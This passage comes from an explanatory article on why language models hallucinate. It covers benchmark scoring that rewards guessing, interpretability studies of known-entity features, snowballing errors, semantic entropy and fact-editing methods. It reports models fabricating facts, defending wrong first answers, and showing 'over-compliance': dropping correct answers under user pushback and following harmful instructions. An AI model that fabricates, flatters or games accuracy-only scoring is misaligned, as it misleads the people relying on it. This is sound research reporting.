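which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives it as 2, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) The guess with a 50% chance of being right now earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −1.

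| Chance that the guess is right | Average score with no penalty | Threshold 75%, penalty 3 | Threshold 90%, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The scoring rule can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers aren't penalized, the model that guesses scores 70 and the other scores 60, even though the guesses include 30 false answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the model that guesses scores 70 − 90, or −20, while the model that abstains still scores 60.

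Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains fabrications. Some of the other nine also use language models as graders, and these graders occasionally accept wrong answers that sound right.

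Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and hallucination researchers have studied such penalties too. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks and state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. They doubt that another specialized hallucination test would change much while most other tests reward guessing.

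Such scoring requires a different kind of calibration from the one in the lower bound. A model can accurately estimate its chance of being right and still write "I don't know" whenever that chance is below the threshold. Abstentions will then be more common in its output than in its training text, so it can have a large δ and avoid the errors that the theorem predicts. Kalai and Vempala had already described post-training as reducing hallucination but worsening calibration in the lower bound's sense.

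The argument shows that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not how much of today's fabrication the tests have caused. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each rule and compare the results. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". Developers also train for things other than benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that several post-training methods have made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They claim only that, as long as leaderboards rank models by accuracy, a developer who teaches a model to abstain may see it fall in the rankings. Training that rewards abstention tests the idea more directly.

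### Why the bear question differs from a birthday

Everyone has a birthday, so a model with no record of Kalai's can only say that it doesn't know the date. A lack of records is more informative about the number of bears in space, because a bear in orbit would have been famous. Someone who has read a great deal about Soviet spaceflight without coming across one can be fairly sure that there was none. To reach the same conclusion, a model has to notice that its training text never mentions one, but pretraining rewards it only for predicting the text it is given.

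We can't use the singleton rate to estimate how often a model will get the bear question wrong, because the theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training, and hardly anyone had asked about Russian space bears before Smith did. Kalai and colleagues treat unfamiliar questions as a separate cause of errors. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and can cause errors in some models.

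Kalai and Vempala mention an unfinished sentence that is even closer to the bear question, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". Like "The first bear in space was named", it may have no true completion, and a model is unlikely to retract it mid-sentence. According to the 2025 paper, word-by-word writing should not be blamed too much, since people also speak one word at a time. ChatGPT was also free to begin its answer to Smith's question with a denial, but that required rejecting an assumption in the question.

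Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, illustrates the idea for its annotators with a question about whether Thomas has found out that Anna skipped school. Answering either "yes" or "no" accepts that she did. Answering Smith's question with any number likewise accepts that there are bears in space.

ChatGPT gave Smith several different numbers, which suggests that none of them was very likely, so a threshold of 75% might well have stopped it from giving any. But a limitation of the proposed scoring rule is that it accepts "I don't know how many", which could still leave a reader thinking that Russia had launched some bears. The rule also counts a response as one error however many falsehoods it contains, so the number 49 would receive the same penalty as the whole article about Marfusha and her porthole.

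In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found false presuppositions in 25% of the questions they collected from online forums where people go for information. The question-answering systems they tested were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed, but struggled to judge whether it was true. Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to the difficulty of finding relevant passages in a large collection of text. Hardly any such passages existed when Smith asked about bears.

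Yu and colleagues also note that most question-answering datasets assume every question has a well-defined answer. A model gains nothing on such a dataset by habitually questioning premises, just as it gains nothing by abstaining when only accuracy is scored. This obstacle is not permanent, since newer models handle obvious false premises much better, according to *MultiHoax*.

The wording of a question can also matter. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. "How many bears have Russians sent into space?" strongly presupposes that they sent some, while "Did Russia ever send a bear into space?" leaves the matter open. Comparing ChatGPT's answers to both would help show how much of its error came from the premise.

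A model can also become too suspicious of what a question presupposes. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking these presuppositions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general. A model that had learned to deny surprising claims about animals in space, without being able to check them, might wrongly tell users that the Soviet Union never sent dogs there.

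### Is fabrication unavoidable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that any language model used to solve every kind of problem will sometimes hallucinate. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the correct output, and use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every function a computer could calculate.

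A standard way to prove such a result is diagonalization. It starts with a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question.

Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) start from the halting problem, the proof that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which has its own impossibility theorem, objects that their argument is mainly about detecting hallucinations. On this reading, Banerjee and colleagues show a practical limit, that nobody can check every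 fact in real time.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, question what Xu and colleagues' theorem means in practice. The theorem holds even if a model is wrong about only one question in an infinite list and nobody ever asks that question. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model that gives every possible text a probability above zero will eventually write a false one, but very rarely if the probabilities of false texts are small enough.

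Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a simple system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never invents anything because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. It also says that no model will ever answer every question correctly, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

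Much of this dispute is about definitions. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" would apparently count as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, while Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response. The two sides' claims, that no model will answer everything correctly and that a model can avoid stating falsehoods, can therefore both be true.

The harder problem is to build a model that avoids falsehoods and is still useful. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. This work shows that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The system with the calculator is an extreme case. It would have told Smith "I don't know" when he asked about the bears, but it would give the same answer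 to almost everything else people ask ChatGPT.

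## What happens inside a model when it invents a name?

Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to any language model regardless of how it works inside, so it can't explain why a model invents a paper by one researcher but answers "I don't know" when asked about another. To find out, researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes to get from a question to the next token. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each containing thousands of computing units called neurons. A neuron's activation shows how strongly it responds to the text at that moment. Neurons typically respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often translate the activations into features, patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or sports.

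### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement that uses 30 million features to roughly reproduce the activity of the model's neurons. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others while Claude answered a question. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by turning features up or down in Claude itself.

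One test used the name Michael Batkin, which was unfamiliar to Claude. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, Claude continued with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing in a chat and told to answer in one word, it apologized and wrote that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

In the chat, features related to sports made the name of a sport more likely, but a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" had a stronger effect and made an apology more likely. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant says it lacks information or when it questions the premise of a question. The chat format activates them directly, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

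A familiar name weakens the "can't answer" features or turns them off. When Claude was asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated more general "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues then changed some of these features by hand, and did the same with questions asking for one paper by a named researcher.

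| Person in the question | Change to the features | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | None | Apologizes |
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" and "known entity" turned up | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | None | "Basketball" |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" turned down | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" turned up | Still does not decline |
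| Josh Batson | None | Apologizes |
| Josh Batson | "Known answer" turned up | Hallucinates |
| Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a paper he did not write |
| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" and "known entity" turned down a lot | Declines |

Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but turning up the features for unknown names should have made Claude decline to answer the question about Jordan, and it didn't. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

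### When the name is familiar but the answer isn't

Claude attributed a famous paper, "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous and helped write the study.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name activated them even though Claude could not name one of his papers. Once these features had suppressed the apology, a well-known paper from his field was a plausible guess.

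ChatGPT made a similar error when it gave bears the names of real dogs. Russia, bears and space are familiar subjects too, so ChatGPT may have answered Smith's question for the same reason that Claude answered the one about Karpathy. But nobody traced ChatGPT's activations, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 may have been much less likely than Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline a question.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma and Llama

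In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features for known and unknown names in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 and 9 billion weights, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete statements about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess could still put a name in the wrong group.

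Ferrando and colleagues gave each feature a separation score, the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. A feature that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Some features might separate known from unknown names only for songs or only for cities, so they took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found the best feature for unknown names the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In the smaller Gemma model, the feature for known names was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the feature for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

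To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" pattern to its activations, it declined to answer almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this pattern, it declined far fewer than usual. Adding the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. These were extreme changes, as in the experiments on Claude, because the added patterns were about twice as large as the model's total activity at that point. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

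Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training used an existing distinction between known and unknown names rather than creating one.

The "unknown" pattern also interferes with the retrieval of facts. Attention heads are model components that move information from one token to another, and some carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" pattern to a known name reduced that weight, so a model that misclassifies a known name as unknown may also fail to retrieve facts it has learned.

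Asking a model whether it recognizes a name is less reliable than reading its activations. Ferrando and colleagues told Gemma to answer yes or no to questions like "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" It leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, much as the chatbot in the M&Ms transcript insisted that its references were real.

### How one false statement leads to the next

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether an early error leads models to make false claims that they would otherwise reject. For example, they asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. When they asked in a new session whether Hale had studied there, it answered no and said he had gone to Bowdoin.

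Researchers wrote 500 questions about senators, 500 about whether a number is prime and 500 about whether a list of 12 flights connects two cities. The prime number and flight questions require several steps, more than a model can do while choosing one token. But GPT-4 began its answers with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT (then using GPT-3.5) did so 98% of the time. The opening word was often wrong, and the models then justified it. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is actually 9685, and 9677 is prime.

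ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claims from each model's explanations and asked that model about them in a new session. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 87%. So most of these claims did not come from a simple lack of knowledge.

The low accuracy does not carry over to ordinary questions. Every number in the set was prime, and none of the senators or routes existed, so a model that tended to start its answers with the wrong word on one set would get most of that set wrong. The follow-up questions were also about false claims, so a model that tends to answer "no" to short factual questions would seem to recognize its errors even if it hadn't detected them.

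Errors fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions. The models then got all the questions about senators right, and their error rates were at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. However, when GPT-4 still gave a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that errors also snowball in longer, open-ended answers, but did not test this. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examines such answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely right after another unsupported claim as right after a supported one. In the largest, it was 2.85 times as likely. Errors also cluster when a model knows nothing about a topic, so a stricter comparison uses only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims.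 The ratio is then 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest.

Larger models can have a higher ratio and still make far fewer errors. If a small model makes an unsupported claim 50% of the time after a supported one and 54% of the time after an unsupported one, its ratio is 1.08. A large model with risks of 10% and 17.1% has a ratio of 1.71. Even the stricter comparison can't fully establish that one error causes the next, because an answer may move from a well-known part of a topic to an obscure one and stay there for several sentences.

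According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text strengthens a model's association with the false output. By the time Smith asked ChatGPT for the bears' names, their conversation contained both a false premise and a wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

Some uncertainty is visible without access to a model's activations, because the model gives different answers when asked the same question again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured how much such answers differ in meaning. In their main experiments, they sampled ten answers to each question, and a language model put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. For example, "49" and "Russia has sent 49 bears into space" would be in one group, and "52" in another.

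If p is the share of answers in a group, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Suppose a chatbot answers Smith's question ten times, and gives 49 five times, 52 three times and 5 twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or about 1.03. Other sets of ten answers would give these values:

| Ten answers about the number of bears | Semantic entropy |
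|---|---|
| Ten different numbers | 2.30 |
| 49 five times, 52 three times, 5 twice | 1.03 |
| 49 nine times, "none" once | 0.33 |
| 49 ten times | 0 |
| "None" ten times, in different words | 0 |

A product could decline to answer or search the web when the value is high. But Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not detect systematic errors. A chatbot that always answers 49 gets the same value as one that always answers correctly. An error may become this consistent once people have written about it, as Copilot's answer about the bears suggests. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

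The method can also miss a false premise that all the answers share. The answers 5, 49 and 52 give different numbers of bears, but all imply that there were some. If someone asked the same chatbot whether Russia had sent any bears into space, it might answer "yes" ten times, and the semantic entropy would be zero.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of that person's life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The same procedure might show that ChatGPT's answers vary on the year Marfusha flew, but miss the false claim that she was a bear if every new answer repeated it.

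Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. They reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.69.

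Some of the remaining errors come from how the method groups answers. For a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as sampling one. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a successor from Oxford, called semantic entropy probes, that needs less computing. A probe is a simple classifier that makes predictions from a model's activations.

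### Neurons that predict false answers

Activations might also help detect errors that a model repeats every time. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict false answers in six Mistral, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of the answer, and trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the answer was false. Their training method makes the classifier ignore most neurons, and it kept fewer than one in a thousand.

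On new trivia questions, the classifiers labeled 70% to 84% of answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues also asked about things that don't exist, such as the maker of a medicine called "volor pri octacap". On these questions, the classifiers' accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five of the models but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. In one Mistral model, the selected neurons reached 91%, only ten points more than random neurons.

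Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor increased, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), rely on misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. Some models, however, became less compliant at intermediate factors.

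The same classifiers also worked better than chance on all six models before post-training. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that errors begin in pretraining, though it doesn't show which feature of pretraining produces the neurons.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. They could again predict false answers, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma, 19 rose and fell closely with neurons the classifier had left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data also gave partly different neurons. The selected neurons therefore help predict false answers, but they aren't the one place in the model where those answers arise.

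When Cavus and colleagues turned off the nine neurons they had selected for trivia questions, Gemma's accuracy fell slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. They take this as confirmation that the neurons affect behavior. However, accuracy was 48.2% in their control with random neurons from the same layers, so more than half of the drop may come from disturbing any neurons in those layers. They also counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy could have fallen because the model guessed less often. Gao and colleagues, too, say that simply suppressing the neurons is not an effective way to control a model.

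### Do models ignore their own signs of error?

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong answer. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and examined its activations just before each answer began. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, one feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, meaning that if one wrong answer and one right answer were picked at random, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed".

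The feature was active before Gemma had written an answer, so it more likely reflects missing information or a difficult question than a judgment about a particular name or date. This isn't enough to conclude that Gemma knew its answer was false. GPT-4's rejection of its own false claims is better evidence about particular claims, but GPT-4 rejected them only when asked about each one separately. We can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-4's activations already contained the rejection while it was writing the false explanation.

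Farquhar and colleagues interpret the success of semantic entropy similarly. They write that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier research suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". They also trained a classifier to predict errors from activations, but it was less accurate on kinds of questions that were not in its training data. A warning system for fabrications would often be used on such questions, because nobody can predict everything people will ask about.

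### How far the findings apply to current models

None of these studies examined the activations of a leading model from 2026. Outside researchers generally need a model's weights to study its activations, so most of this work uses smaller models whose weights are public. Semantic entropy needs only the model's answers, so anyone can calculate the simple version for a current chatbot.

Similar features for familiar names appear in Claude, Gemma and Llama, so other models trained in similar ways probably have them too. Their importance in much larger models is uncertain. Changing these features had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, and Gao and colleagues found that changing the selected neurons affected their three larger models less than their three smaller ones.

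Zhang and colleagues' results depended on models that answered first and explained afterward. Models that reason before they answer should be less likely to commit to a wrong first word, but a false step in their reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. In one of the flight problems, ChatGPT reasoned step by step and listed three flights from a city that had only two. It then gave the nonexistent flight as the only one that could lead to the destination.

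## How can a developer correct one false claim?

Suppose OpenAI had read Gary Smith's article in February 2023 and wanted ChatGPT to stop saying that Russia had sent 49 bears into space. OpenAI could train the model on a corrected answer, edit a few of its weights directly, train it on many documents that state the truth, or put a filter between the model and the user. An engineer could not simply delete the claim, because the weights contain no separate entry for it. Asking a similar question that nobody has complained about, such as "How many wolves have Russians sent into space?", can help show whether each repair also corrects related errors. Russia has sent neither bears nor wolves into space.

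### Training on a corrected answer

The simplest repair is a small addition to ordinary post-training. Someone writes a good reply to the question, such as "None. The Soviet Union sent dogs into space, but never a bear", and the developer fine-tunes the model on it. For each token of the reply, the training program calculates a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. If the model gave "None" a probability of 0.02, the loss for that token is 3.9. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the loss is 0.1.

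The developer doesn't directly control how far this correction spreads, because the weights that changed also help to produce answers about wolves, dogs and other subjects. After training on a few examples in nearly the same words, the model might give the right answer about bears but still give a made-up number for wolves. After training on many examples about different animals, it would probably answer "none" for wolves too, but it might also answer "none" for tortoises, which would be wrong because the Soviet Union sent two around the Moon in 1968.

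### The dispute over GPT-3's answers

In 2022, Smith thought he had caught OpenAI correcting GPT-3's answers one at a time. In January he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The answers contradicted each other, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" After he published them, he asked twice more on March 18, and both answers advised against it. He also asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. GPT-3 first answered that there was no definitive answer, but a day later it recommended the match. When he changed the choice to a box or a match, the answer was evasive again.

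Smith had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, to label data. He concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand, and the statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the claim. OpenAI did use contractors, but in a January 2022 post, quoted in the MetaFilter thread started by clawsoon (2022), *A skeptical eye on OpenAI and GPT-3*, the company had said that they wrote example responses to its customers' prompts and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data. When Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, asked about Smith's claim, a spokesperson told her that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith acknowledged his mistake, and Gelman changed his headline.

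More likely, the answers changed overnight because Smith had used two different models. Someone who repeated his questions found that the answers from March 18 matched an older version, text-davinci-001, and those from March 19 matched the newer text-davinci-002. Chance also played a part, since another person who repeated the campfire question several times got both "A match" and "You can start a campfire with either a match or a bat." One answer also got worse, which would be odd if a contractor had written the correction by hand. GPT-3's answer on March 19 was that Smith should not use random numbers to grade his students, but on March 28 its answer was that this was an interesting question with no single answer.

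clawsoon was not fully convinced. If fine-tuning fits the human examples so closely that only the exact question gets a better answer, the result is much the same as replacing answers by hand. Somebody would have to add a rule for "match or bat", then one for "box or match", and so on. This is a real risk of the method, but nobody showed that it had happened here. OpenAI did use customers' prompts, so Smith's questions could have been among them, but the company did not publish the data.

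### Editing a fact with ROME

Model editing is meant to avoid this uncertainty by finding the weights that produce a particular fact and changing only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its activations. Next they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at only one token in one layer.

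Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of these points. Most of the effect at that token came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues therefore suggested that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

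Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one of the module's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, called the key, represents the subject. Multiplying it by W gives the value, another list of numbers that carries what the model associates with the subject. To attach a new value v\* to the key k\*, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

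The matrix C describes which keys usually occur, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that disturbs the table's other entries least. To get k\*, ROME places the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averages the module's activations at the end of the name. To get v\*, it searches for a value that makes the new answer likely while changing how the model completes "[subject] is a" as little as possible.

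For the bears, a developer might choose the sentence "The number of bears that Russians have sent into space is", with "bears" as the subject and "zero" as the new answer. The formula also shows what would happen to other animals. For any other key k, the edit moves the output by the same amount as for bears, multiplied by

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

If this fraction were 0 for wolves, the edit would not change that module's output for wolves. If it were 0.4, the output would change 40% as much as it does for bears, which might be enough to correct the number of wolves the model states. But the fraction might also be 0.4 for dogs, and then the edit would push a correct answer about dogs toward "zero".

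Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the sentence. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still the more likely one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. With ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, that figure fell to 40.4%. These percentages only compare the probabilities of two answers, and a model can still write something else when the new answer is more likely than the old one.

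An edit can also lead to new fabrications. After Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which wasn't part of the edit. They warn that a model will generate plausible but unsupported claims even after a successful edit. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change the answer to what Seattle's iconic landmark is. A version of ChatGPT edited to say that the number of bears in space is zero might therefore still complete "The first bear in space was named" with "Misha".

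### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its makers intended it for studying models rather than for large-scale repairs. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor called MEMIT, which stores many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. The change to each layer's matrix is

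Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the keys for all the new facts, R is the difference between the values the developer wants and the current ones, and C₀ represents the facts already in the layer. ROME makes the new value exact, whereas MEMIT balances storing the new facts accurately against preserving the old ones. With a larger C₀, the layer preserves the old facts better but stores the new ones less precisely.

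"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" tested two methods of editing a model's weights, MEMIT and ROME, by inserting 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. After the MEMIT edits, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the reworded ones, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After the same edits with ROME, made one after another, accuracy was only 21.0% on the edited questions and fell to 0.9% on unrelated facts.

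With MEMIT, a developer could correct the answers for bears, wolves and thousands of other animals at once, but somebody would have to list them. New complaints would also keep arriving after the first batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test of this situation, in which MEMIT was used to edit GPT-J repeatedly, with 2,000 examples. The edits increasingly affected other facts in the model, although MEMIT held up longer than ROME.

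### Do related answers change too?

If Lionel Messi moves to a different team, his league and country of residence may change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then

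- draw the logical conclusion that Prince is Carminowe's brother
- include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do
- name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answer for Prince Roger Nelson, his full name
- still list his sister, Tyka Nelson
- leave other facts, such as who his mother is, unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and related questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged 38% to 66% accuracy across these tests. The edited models did well with alternative names but often failed to draw logical conclusions, especially about popular subjects, which have more consequences to update. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on the logical questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

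Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question worked better than changing the weights. With LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. OpenAI could do something similar by adding "No bear has flown in space" to ChatGPT's standing instructions. But this wouldn't change the model itself, and OpenAI would have to add another sentence for every error somebody found.

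The number of bears also has consequences. If it is zero, there was no first bear, no bear named Marfusha and no record-breaking flight by Mishka and Masha. The number of wolves doesn't follow from the number of bears, because a country could send wolves into space without sending any bears. An edit could therefore pass every test in RippleEdits and leave an invented number of wolves in place.

### Weaker results in realistic tests

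Early tests of model editing were easier than ordinary use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 entries from three sets of ordinary factual questions. They used six methods to correct questions that the models had got wrong, with a separate edit for each question. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model:

| Method | Success in the usual editing test | Success in the realistic test |
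|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |

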